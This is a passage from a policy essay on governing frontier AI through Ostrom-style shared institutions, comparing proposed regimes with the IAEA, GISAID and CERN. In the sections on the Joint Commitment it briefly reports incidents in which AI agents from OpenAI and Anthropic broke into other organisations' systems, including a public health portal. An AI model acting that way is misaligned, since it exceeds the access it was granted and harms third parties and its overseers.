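Rival authorities don't always weaken a standard. The developer of a frontier model usually sells it in every American state and has to obey all their laws, so the strictest state effectively sets the rule for everybody, unless the developer is willing to leave that state. But users who choose among computing centres can pick the laxest one.

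OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn the common elements of state laws on frontier AI into a national law that pre-empts, or overrides, state laws on the same risks. California, New York and Illinois have written similar laws. The national law would require developers to evaluate severe risks, publish their safety plans, hire an outside auditor every year, report serious incidents, secure unreleased weights and protect whistleblowers, with enforceable penalties. States would remain free to act in areas such as child protection, electricity and AI education.

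The first step is close to what Ostrom admired, since several authorities try out rules and learn from each other. The last step ends the states' right to make rules on frontier safety. A reasonable argument for it is that different testing and reporting rules in 50 states would cost developers a lot of money, and the same model is no safer in Ohio than in Texas. But pre-emption would lower the standard if Congress settled on something weaker than the strictest state's law, and states could no longer respond to a new danger while Congress debated it. A federal floor would avoid both problems but create more paperwork.

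The federal layer OpenAI proposes would also be weak. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release without penalty. The second body in the arithmetic above reduces the risk because it can refuse, but CAISI could only embarrass a developer, which would have to publish the findings and its response. OpenAI would add one real penalty, a ban on federal agencies using unevaluated frontier systems. OpenAI sensibly argues that a young institution should build expertise before it takes on more authority, but as a developer that would face one law and no veto, it has an obvious interest in that argument.

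American legal writers disagree about which level of government to start with. Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that Congress must act, not just the states, because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues that unless Congress acts, states have a political opening and a moral duty to protect their citizens. Both allow for a federal law, so the practical question is whether state laws stay in force while Congress decides. Pre-empting them before a federal standard exists would leave no standard in place.

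### The safety institutes

The international network of AI safety institutes comes closest to Ostrom's shared crime laboratory. It began in November 2024 with ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the EU, and they have tested models together. In an early joint exercise, small differences in method affected the results, so even under a common standard a model could pass in one country and fail in another on the same questions.

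OpenAI hopes the network will develop shared methods and eventually help governments judge whether others are applying agreed safeguards. The network can't give its members orders. It would support a common standard mainly by telling all of them about dangers that one institute has found, much as computing centres can warn each other by sharing their refusals. Its members also depend on their own governments. Wallsten points out that the US government dismantled and repurposed its AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, in less than two years.

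### A frontier system run by several states

A joint laboratory would go further by putting one body in charge of the models themselves. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an extreme version in 2023, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on advanced AI development by anyone else and share the benefits.

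Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would start smaller, with a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. They would agree on a pilot project, run it, and gradually invest more based on what they learned. Later they would merge the remaining frontier projects into it, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Members would join partly to get advanced chips. Belfield expects such a project to be more legitimate and more secure than one run by a large technology company or a single state.

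Whether a joint project makes the world safer depends a good deal on whether it replaces other projects. If six developers each have a 2 percent chance a year of losing control of a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does is 11 percent. Adding a seventh, owned by governments and no more careful than the rest, raises it to 13 percent. Merging all seven into one equally careful developer cuts it to 2 percent. To reduce the total risk, a "CERN for AI" that worked alongside the companies would therefore have to be much safer than them or produce safety research that they all used. A monopoly would reduce the risk more but would also concentrate enormous power, so its voting rules would matter a great deal.

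CERN gives each member state one vote. Suppose ten states vote on whether to release a model, and each has a 20 percent chance of misjudging it, regardless of whether the model is dangerous or safe.

| Votes needed for release | Chance of releasing a dangerous model | Chance of releasing a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 0.6% | 97% |
| 8 of 10 | 0.008% | 68% |
| All 10 | 0.00001% | 11% |

The middle column is too optimistic, because the members would mostly rely on the same test results. If those tests missed a danger, ten votes would be little better than one. Unanimity would also give every member a veto that it could trade for unrelated concessions. But the table does show that if votes were proportional to funding, a state that paid 60 percent of the bill would decide alone, and the project would release dangerous models 20 percent of the time. The largest funder would probably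 insist on controlling spending, but it might accept an equal vote on safety.

A joint project would attract the best foreign spies, so it would need security at SL4 or SL5, the top two levels of a scale from the research organisation RAND. Belfield, who cites the scale, wrote in 2024 that no company had reached SL3, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Members may want copies of the weights at home in case the others cut them off. If each copy had an independent 2 percent chance of being stolen each year, ten national copies would bring the chance of at least one theft to 18 percent a year. Keeping the weights at one site and giving members hosted access is much safer.

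A single site has a single host, however, and the host can shut models down, as the US government did with two models for 18 days in June 2026 (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Members of a joint project would want a treaty that stopped the host from doing this alone, and perhaps a second site in another country that could take over.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, which is one reason to consider an international monopoly instead. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than restrictions on many developers, though states would give up some sovereignty. Many scholars and policymakers favoured an international monopoly on nuclear technology in the 1940s. It is too early to tell which approach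 is feasible for AI.

### Three powers that disagree

*In search of a global governance mechanism for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2025 article in Global Public Policy and Governance, applies research on common-pool resources to the United States, China and the EU. It recommends a polycentric arrangement with several levels and strong enforcement, supported by international organisations. According to Orange Pill Wiki's *AI Governance (Ostromian Reading)*, the article attributes governance failures so far mostly to poor coordination and less to a lack of capacity, and expects this arrangement to work better than any single central body.

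That diagnosis is hopeful, because governments with the same goals can often coordinate once they trust each other, but Wallsten gives reasons to doubt that their goals match. China has proposed a global AI organisation under its own leadership as an alternative to the Western summits and institutes. The United States and Britain refused to sign the 2025 Paris summit statement, the Americans because it leaned too far towards regulation and the British because it did too little on governance and security.

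The polycentric approach handles this kind of disagreement better than a single treaty would. Governments that can't agree on a regulator may still agree to screen biology models, and some can start before others. Much of what this approach needs already exists. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* lists agreements in the G7 and ASEAN, EU legislation, the safety institutes, technical standards bodies, a Council of Europe convention and a UN scientific panel. Bennett School (2026) analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies and found that much of the world is building AI governance around shared domestic problems, while Western officials concentrate on the race between America and China.

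Strong enforcement is the harder part. Without a central authority, the three powers would have to punish each other, for instance by refusing chips or market access, and each would be reluctant to go first. A developer or user could also choose the laxest of the three, the same problem the 20 centres have, on a larger scale.

### One treaty agency

The main alternative is an agency created by treaty, usually modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In Belfield's version, governments would first regulate their own developers, in stages that become stricter as AI becomes more capable.

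1. Developers assess the risks of a frontier training run before they start it, and regulators may eventually have to approve it.
2. They protect their systems and weights against theft, with help from intelligence agencies at the highest levels.
3. Data centres report how customers use their chips, and auditors check the reports.
4. Regulators decide whether a high-risk model may be released.

An International AI Agency would then certify each country's regime. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, a country without a certified regime could not import advanced chips. That threat might work because few companies make the equipment. Belfield counts one to three firms at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list.

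This is also a nested system, since the agency would check governments and governments would check companies. Unlike the polycentric approach, it has one body at the top that can exclude a country. It also does well on the 20-centre arithmetic, because a refusal by that body would apply in every country that makes or ships chips.

Belfield's regime is weakest in how it decides what to monitor. It starts from runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and he grants that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would make his plans less compelling. O'Brien and colleagues simulated an attack that retrained a filtered model on biological threats, which would take about one eight-millionth of that threshold. An agency that monitored only the largest runs would see the frontier developers but miss a person adapting published weights. The import ban would also do little to deter a country that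 makes its own advanced chips.

Just Security's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) is more confident about monitoring and holds that outsiders can verify, report on and audit frontier development. They would also need the legal authority to do so. Tech Policy Press' *The world has arms control regimes* says the agency that oversees the chemical weapons treaty reported in March 2026 that AI was already changing chemical research. The agency can consult AI companies, but it can't make one in San Francisco hand over its safety tests. Treaties bind governments, so national laws would have to give inspectors access to the companies.

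Treaties can be built in steps. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes a general agreement on objectives and procedures, followed by protocols on the most urgent issues. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer was agreed this way, two years after a vaguer convention. Singapore has proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, according to a headline in The Straits Times (2026). A treaty can also leave details to separate agreements. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* calls its own numerical limits guesses and notes that, under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, each country agreed its inspection arrangements separately with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Separate agreements can suit local conditions, in line with Ostrom's second principle, but they also let one country negotiate weaker inspections than its neighbours.

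### Tradable permits

Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* proposes putting a price on compute for high-stakes training runs. A regulator would cap the total compute available for these runs, and developers would need tradable permits for their share. Independent evaluators would rate each developer's safeguards, and those with poor ratings would need more permits for the same run. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the scheme, and some of the permit auction revenue could pay for auditors in countries that have none. The scheme is modelled on the EU's carbon market, which started badly because officials issued too many permits. Emissions under that market have since fallen by about 47 percent.

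Suppose two developers each plan a run of 100 units, and each permit costs 1 million dollars. The careful developer needs 80 permits and the careless one needs 150, so the careful one saves 70 million dollars. A developer could spend up to that amount on safeguards without losing money, which gives it a stronger incentive to be careful than a voluntary promise would.

A cap limits how many dangerous things people do, which suits carbon, because a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from, but suits catastrophes less well. If 20 runs a year each have a 1 percent chance of ending in disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 18 percent. Halving the number of runs would lower it to 10 percent, while cutting the risk of each run to 0.1 percent would lower it to 2 percent. Under the permit scheme, a rich and careless developer could buy the 150 permits. Christoph acknowledges that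 compute is not the same as harm, and that developers might split their runs to stay below the threshold. A permit market therefore makes more sense on top of a minimum standard than in place of one. The market would also need nearly every country with large data centres to join, or runs would move to the others.

### The Joint Commitment

Self-regulation has the most political support in Washington. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, staff with the power to stop models from hacking into other systems, and outside audits whose findings go to an independent board-level committee. President Trump also signed it and called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way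 to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report, links the pact to incidents that summer in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other companies' systems. In a poll that month, 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety but did not say who would sit on it.

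On paper this looks like Ostrom's seventh principle, because the people who run the systems make their own rules and the government recognises them. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step that leaves some questions open. Self-written rules have advantages, since the companies know their systems better than any regulator and can change a rule in a week.

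The resemblance does not extend to monitoring. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, reports Mark Zuckerberg's explanation that each company's own board receives the audits, and notes that no public authority does. Competitors don't receive them either. A Valencian farmer kept to the rules partly because he could see that his neighbours did, whereas under the pact each company would hire an auditor who reported only to that company. Amodei and Altman had both called for slower progress that month, and each would have wanted proof that the other was slowing down, which the pact does not provide.

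The arrangement gives no role to the outsiders who could suffer, and it has no sanctions, graduated or otherwise. Earlier voluntary promises are not encouraging. Wallsten reports that companies were uneven in keeping the commitments they made to the White House in 2023. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its categorical promise not to train models above certain levels of ability without proven safeguards, and cited competition as a reason. Görgen reports that OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, and told the government on 10 September through a public mailbox.

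Zuckerberg called the pact "a start". It would be more useful if the companies sent their audits to one another, or to a common body with the power to publish them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning a joint standards body since July and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to Görgen. If that body could see every member's audits and suspend a member, it would provide some of the mutual monitoring that the pact lacks. It would still answer to the developers, so governments would need to set minimum standards to limit harm to everyone else.

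### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants governments to agree on such a floor. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". According to the prime minister's office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. In early December the compact was still a proposal for other governments to negotiate.

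Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, although a parliamentary committee had asked for such a law in September. Reverse federalism works in the opposite order, with local laws coming first and the common rule copying them. Starting with international principles could give every country the same minimum from the outset. But the countries would have little tested national law to copy, and Britain would have no dedicated statute to offer as an example.

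The G20 is a sensible size for a safety compact, since about 20 governments and two regional unions can bargain in one room, and they include the United States, China and India. It leaves out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and Switzerland, which published Apertus. The most important clause would be the one on independent checks. The companies have already accepted outside audits that report to their own boards, so a compact that required only this would add little. Sending the results to the other members' safety institutes would let governments check on each other, much as Valencia's farmers could see each other's irrigation gates.

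Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that fast progress on global AI governance may become politically possible only in a crisis. Governments would then have to write the rules in a hurry. Drafting the compact's rules on disclosure and inspection in 2027 would at least give them a text to work from.

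## How have earlier institutions shared dual-use resources?

Proposals for an international AI agency usually draw on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and proposals for a joint laboratory draw on CERN. Both institutions have records going back about seventy years. The sharing of virus samples and their genetic sequences is a newer and more disputed case, but a sequence resembles a model's weights in that anyone who has it can copy it. The same questions apply to all three cases: what members share, who may use it, who monitors compliance, what happens to violators, and whether members kept to the agreed standard.

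### Uranium that inspectors can weigh

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers put uranium into an international pool, from which a new agency would supply power stations, hospitals and farms. The IAEA opened in 1957, but the pool stayed small because countries preferred to buy reactors and fuel from one another. The agency's main job became checking that nobody used the fuel for bombs.

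Those checks rest on the non-proliferation treaty, which took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to build any, and in return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology. Each signs a safeguards agreement that requires it to declare all its nuclear material and let the agency's inspectors verify the declaration. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their weapons and choose which civilian sites to open to inspectors. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

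IAEA inspectors count containers of nuclear material, weigh and measure a sample of them, and leave seals and cameras behind. Two figures guide how much they check. The "significant quantity" is roughly what a state would need for one bomb, which the agency sets at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. The "detection time" is how soon inspectors should notice that this amount is missing, and it depends on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon. It is one month for highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for ordinary reactor fuel.

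Because a bomb takes a lot of material, inspectors can check a sample. Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each with 2.5 kilograms of uranium-235. A state would have to empty ten cans to get enough for a bomb. If inspectors open *n* cans at random, the chance that they miss all ten is about (1 − *n*/200)¹⁰, so opening 42 cans gives them a 90 percent chance of catching the theft. If one can were enough for a bomb, they would have to open 180 to have the same chance.

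### A bank for reactor fuel

A country that fears losing its nuclear fuel supply has an incentive to build its own enrichment plant, which can also make bomb material. To reduce this incentive, the IAEA has since 2019 kept a reserve of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fill the core of one large reactor, at a factory in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. Donors including the investor Warren Buffett, the United States and the EU gave about $150 million for the reserve.

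A state can buy low-enriched uranium from the International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank at the market price if its supply has failed and it cannot get fuel elsewhere. It must also have a full safeguards agreement in force and no open dispute with the agency over its obligations. The agency's board approved these conditions in 2010, and the director general applies them, so board members do not vote on individual requests.

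Shared AI has no reserve like the uranium bank in Oskemen. A bank with published conditions could have supplied a substitute when ENISA lost its frontier model in June 2026. It would cost more to maintain than the uranium bank, because chips and models go out of date within a few years, while uranium keeps for decades.

### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Under the agency's statute, inspectors report a state's breach of its agreement to the director general, who informs the 35-nation Board of Governors. The board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to all members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. If the state does nothing, the board can cut off assistance, ask for the return of materials and suspend the state's membership rights. These penalties escalate in the way Ostrom described, but severe ones, such as economic sanctions, require action by the Security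 Council, where five states hold a veto.

Iraq evaded nuclear inspections without diverting the material being inspected. In the 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared fuel in place. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret enrichment programme, some of it in other buildings on the same site. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take environmental samples. In March 2003, inspectors reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States, which claimed it had, invaded that month and found no revived programme.

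The inspectors detected North Korea's violation early. In 1992 their samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The board reported it to the Security Council in 1993, and in 1994 a deal with the United States froze the reactor. When the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors have not been back since 2009. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6* (2026) shows that North Korea was still on the board's agenda in September 2026.

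Iran's case went through every stage of enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations in 2005, the Security Council imposed sanctions from 2006, and a 2015 agreement limited Iran's enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. On 12 June 2025 the board again declared Iran in breach. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States soon joined in.

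Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. When they last checked, it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten and a half significant quantities, which fits the director general's warning that it could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Inspectors are supposed to verify such material every month but have not done so for about 17 months.

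In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors were back at many facilities that the attacks had spared. But the United States and Israel struck Iran again from 28 February 2026, and in the quarter before the board's November meeting the agency inspected only the Bushehr power station, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). They were due to visit on the day the first attacks began, and the agency does not know exactly where the plant is.

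Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) reports that Iran suspended cooperation under a law enacted in July 2025, citing security and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes. The Associated Press reported that Iran also objected to an American offer of up to 20 million dollars for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to keep what it learns confidential. Whatever Iran's motives, the worry is practical, because an inspector's notes on where the uranium is could also be used to choose targets. A government that let foreign inspectors into its data centres would have the same worry, and would also fear that they might leak model weights.

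The standard has held better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Only North Korea has joined the treaty and then left it to build a bomb. Inspections are not the only reason, because several countries that could have built a bomb, such as Japan and Germany, were under American protection.

The agency's inspections depend on bomb material being scarce, heavy and slow to make. The closest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, which few companies can make and which inspectors can count. But the agency's detection times would suit only some AI activities. An inspector who came every fortnight would probably catch a frontier training run, which lasts weeks, but not the kind of retraining that O'Brien and colleagues simulated, which would take one chip about ten hours. Inspectors would also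 struggle to find that chip, because nobody knows where the individual chips are.

### Virus data that anyone can copy

In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 bird flu samples to the World Health Organization (WHO). It had learned that a company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that most Indonesians would probably be unable to afford. Scientists were then setting up GISAID, a database for flu sequences. It aimed to persuade countries to share by protecting their interest in what they shared. According to the *Database Access Agreement*, GISAID's founders worked out the access rules with health authorities, flu researchers and drug developers over the 18 months to May 2008. GISAID later became the main store of covid sequences.

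The alternative was an older group of archives in the United States, Europe and Japan, which let anyone use their sequences without restriction. This is open access in Ostrom's sense. According to *Towards a post-pandemic future for global pathogen genome sequencing*, it is ideal in many ways, but it only serves public health if laboratories are comfortable uploading the sequences they produce.

GISAID asks users to identify themselves, and a Gmail address can delay an application. Members must credit the laboratories that supplied the data and, where appropriate, collaborate with those that collected the samples. They may not restrict others' use of the data, for example through patents, or share it with anyone who has not registered. Anthropic's vetted cyber users accept a similar ban on sharing access. GISAID enforces a standard of credit and control, and none of its main terms concerns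 weapons. A registered user who wanted to make a virus more dangerous could comply with all those terms until publication.

GISAID's enforcement has caused bitter disputes. In March 2023 it suspended a group of scientists who had analysed sequences from a market in Wuhan for clues to covid's origin. GISAID (2023) told the group by email that researchers affiliated with China's Center for Disease Control had complained about the use of their data. GISAID's spokesperson told Science Chronicle (2025) that most of the scientists had ignored its request for comment and published anyway. The scientists denied breaking the terms. GISAID temporarily lifted the ban, but by then it had shut out people studying a question in which the complainants' government had a large stake.

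A later dispute concerned the automatic data feeds that GISAID had granted to a few services that track variants. In October 2025, GISAID cut the feed to Nextstrain, the most widely used of these services, according to Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database*. GISAID later gave its reasons for ending four such feeds in *Facts surrounding data-related complaints, 20 January 2026* (2026).

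- One user had given others the password and let unregistered people see the data.
- A second had let a dashboard go stale while still collecting data. A letter from GISAID (2026) to this developer cites a gap of 46 days between two downloads.
- A third had promised to show only totals, but the site let anonymous visitors download details of more than 17 million viruses.
- A fourth offered regional data packages that few people downloaded any more.

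The third case is a plain violation if GISAID's account is right. The fourth describes low use, which breaks no rule, and matches Nextstrain's situation. Nextstrain (2025) called the download figures a "red herring"; its public dashboard had drawn more than 36,000 visitors in seven months. In February 2026, Nextstrain's *Joint response to GISAID regarding termination of SARS-CoV-2 data feeds* (2026) accused GISAID of rewriting history. Members of three other affected projects joined the response.

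Parts of this look like Ostrom's principles at work. The four users kept their ordinary access, so the penalty was partial, and GISAID's Compliance Board heard an appeal from the second. But the board belongs to GISAID and upheld its decision. GISAID conceded in an earlier statement that its governance had not kept up with its growth. The 2008 rules came out of wide consultation, but critics complain that users now have little say in how GISAID applies them.

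GISAID cannot take back a sequence that someone has copied. It asked the second developer to delete everything and confirm the deletion, but could do little more. Its leverage came from the need for fresh data. Viruses keep changing, so a service that loses its feed is soon tracking outdated variants. Nextstrain's *Interruption to GISAID-based SARS-CoV-2 sequence analyses* (2025) stressed how much early warning depends on such tools.

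Losing access to frontier AI is a penalty to some degree, because providers replace their hosted models every few months and a customer who is cut off falls behind. The threat of being cut off restrains people who need the next version, but not someone who needs only one old sequence of a dangerous virus or one old set of model weights.

### Who gets the vaccines?

Indonesia's complaint was about benefits, and WHO has been trying to settle it ever since. In 2011, WHO's members agreed on a scheme for pandemic flu, under which manufacturers that receive virus samples promise some of their vaccines or other help in return. On 20 May 2025, according to WHO, they adopted a Pandemic Agreement meant to cover other diseases too. It can't take effect without an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing", which members still haven't agreed on. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns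 To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, quoted Algeria, speaking for the African countries, on access and benefits: "Neither can be implemented at the expense of the other."

*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two proposed designs for sharing pathogen samples and data. Under the African countries' federated model, samples and raw data stay in the country or region that produced them, and users must sign a binding contract to get access. The EU's hybrid model would link existing laboratories and databases through common rules and allow different kinds of access. Both would give each sample an identifier that stays attached to any sequence made from it, so that people can trace where it went. More than 80 states have proposed standard contracts that would bind users from the start. The EU and other rich countries fear that these contracts would slow research and push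 companies to get the data elsewhere.

James Love, who runs the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, argues that tying benefits to pathogen access gives poorer countries little leverage, because companies can find the same pathogen elsewhere. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, Love (2026) argues that governments have more leverage over manufacturers when they authorise and buy a vaccine, so the duty to share benefits should apply then. In November, Pakistan's delegate gave a reasonable answer, reported by Cullinan, that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as getting it quickly, lawfully and traceably, and that countries will share faster if they can see what they will get in return.

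Applied to AI, this would work much like the copyleft licence that Stasenko proposes. A government could also require companies that sell services built on a public model to share their safety findings. This approach would have the same gap, since an attacker has no product to license.

In May 2026 WHO's members gave themselves another year to finish the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). They made some progress in a calm September round but reached no consensus (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). After the November round, WHO confirmed the aim of finishing in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2027 (*Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Nearly 20 years after Indonesia's refusal, there is still no general rule on what a country gets for sharing a dangerous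 virus.

### Physics with little military value

CERN began in 1954 with twelve member states, some of which had been at war with each other nine years earlier. *Collaborative Advantage* (Lynn and Salzman, *Issues in Science and Technology*, 2023) examines it through Ostrom's principles. Many European physicists wanted to study particles without going to the United States or the Soviet Union, where such research was close to weapons work. The founding convention therefore states that CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

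CERN's members share expensive machines, whose beam time is subtractable, like computing time. Scientists from non-member countries can also use them, and by 2020 CERN had 11,399 users from 78 countries. Slovenia became the 25th full member in 2025. Other countries are associate members or observers, including the United States, which contributed $531 million to CERN's largest collider.

Each member sends two delegates to the governing council, one for its government and one for its scientists. Members pay according to the size of their economies, but each has one vote. When Lynn and Salzman wrote, Germany paid about 21 percent of the budget and Serbia less than a quarter of a percent. On the 2020 budget of 1.25 billion dollars, those shares come to about 260 million dollars for Germany and under 3 million for Serbia.

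CERN's model may be hard to copy for frontier AI. OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 are about 50 billion dollars, forty times CERN's annual budget. If a laboratory of that size used CERN's scale of contributions, Germany would pay over 10 billion dollars a year, and the German public might not accept only one of 25 votes in return. Serbia's share could reach 125 million dollars.

CERN has no equivalent of nuclear inspectors and little need for them. Committees of scientists decide which experiments run, and rival teams check each other's results by looking for the same particles with two large detectors at the main collider. The penalties in the convention mostly concern money. A state that owes more than about two years' contributions loses its vote, and the council can expel a member that fails in its essential obligations. Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain in 1969 without putting anyone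 in danger.

Russia never became a member of CERN, but it had been an observer since 1993, and Russian institutes worked on many experiments there. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status and stopped new joint projects, then let the cooperation agreement expire in November 2024. Hundreds of scientists at Russian institutes lost their access unless they moved to an employer elsewhere. CERN kept its separate agreement with an international institute near Moscow, despite Ukraine's opposition.

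Russia had not broken any of CERN's rules. The members ended cooperation with Russia because of an outside dispute, as the American government did when it cut off foreign users of Fable 5, but they took more than two years and gave scientists time to find other jobs. A laboratory can accept that delay when the most sensitive thing a departing user can take home is data on particle collisions.

CERN's ban on military work has held, mainly because members give up so little by accepting it. Britain and France both built hydrogen bombs in their own laboratories while they belonged to CERN. Lynn and Salzman give more credit to CERN's governance, which they think protected it from capture by military and commercial interests. Its equal votes and shared costs probably explain why small countries stayed. But no one has tested whether those votes would keep out the armed forces of a member that badly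 wanted the results.

Frontier models lack this protection, since a spy agency could use a model's skill at finding software flaws as soon as the model acquires it. Applying CERN's publication rule to model weights would also do harm. A "CERN for AI" could copy CERN's council and scale of contributions, publish its safety research, and keep the weights on its own machines. Closed weights would remove the openness that reassured CERN's members that nobody was cheating, so the institution would need inspectors.

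### The three cases and the eight principles

The table compares the three cases with Ostrom's design principles. The entries are judgements, and a specialist in any one case might change some of them.

| Principle | Nuclear safeguards | GISAID | CERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Clear for declared material, weak for hidden sites | Registered users, but copies escape | Clear membership, with open results |
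| 2. Benefits match burdens | Partly, since five states keep their weapons | Disputed, and the subject of the WHO talks | Yes, states pay by size of economy |
| 3. Collective choice | Partly, through a 35-nation board | Wide consultation at the start, little since | Strong, one vote per member |
| 4. Monitoring | Strong where states admit inspectors | Audits by the operator | Scientists check each other's results |
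| 5. Graduated sanctions | Yes, but the heavy ones need the Security Council | Loss of a feed, then suspension | Loss of vote, then membership |
| 6. Dispute resolution | Slow and political | An internal board | The council, which seeks consensus |
| 7. Right to organise | Strong, but members can also leave | Governments leave its rules standing | Strong, under its own treaty |
| 8. Nested enterprises | National authorities under the agency | Weak | National institutes within joint experiments |

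Of the three, nuclear safeguards have the best monitoring and the worst violations, while CERN has hardly any monitors and no serious violations. This does not mean that monitoring is useless, because states put inspectors where the temptation to cheat is greatest, just as villages in Himachal Pradesh hired guards for forests already in poor condition.

All three institutions have the right to organise, Ostrom's seventh principle. Among states this right goes further, because a member that dislikes the rules can leave, as North Korea did after giving one day's notice instead of the required three months. A departing state can also keep the technology it has acquired, whereas a Valencian farmer could not take the canal with him.

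### What three cases can show

Famous institutions are a poor sample for testing Ostrom's principles. People who write about AI governance cite the IAEA and CERN because both have lasted, and they tend to leave out institutions that failed. The cases also differ in so many ways that almost any principle might seem to explain the results. In the table, collective choice is strongest at CERN, weaker in the nuclear system and weakest at GISAID, and one could argue that the three institutions have succeeded in the same order. That match could be chance. If the institutions' order on each principle were random, it would match their order of success one time in six, so with eight independent principles the chance of at least one match would be 1 − (5/6)⁸, or 77 percent.

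In *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. They argued that no existing institution can be "copy-pasted" for frontier AI, partly because tests of a model cannot prove that it is safe, and they advised the UN to build shared norms before trying technical regulation. The case for delaying technical regulation is now weaker, because governments and companies test models far more thoroughly than they did in 2023. Tests still cannot prove safety, though. An inspector who weighs a can of uranium knows what is in it, while a tester who fails to get a dangerous answer from a model may have asked the wrong questions.

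A single case can refute a claim that something can't happen. More than 180 states have accepted foreign inspectors or the duty to admit them, so governments can agree to inspection. CERN's members have paid very unequal amounts for equal votes since the 1950s, so states can accept that arrangement too. But North Korea's case shows that catching a violation early isn't always enough to stop it.

Case studies can also show how a failure came about, which statistical studies of villages and forests mostly can't. Inspectors missed Iraq's programme because they checked only what Iraq had declared, a fault the Additional Protocol addressed. An AI agency that audited only the data centres a government declared would repeat this mistake.

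The choice of cases omits a less encouraging one, the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. The treaty has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing it. An inspector learns very little from weighing a dangerous culture, because it can grow from a tiny sample. In this respect, AI is more like biology than uranium.
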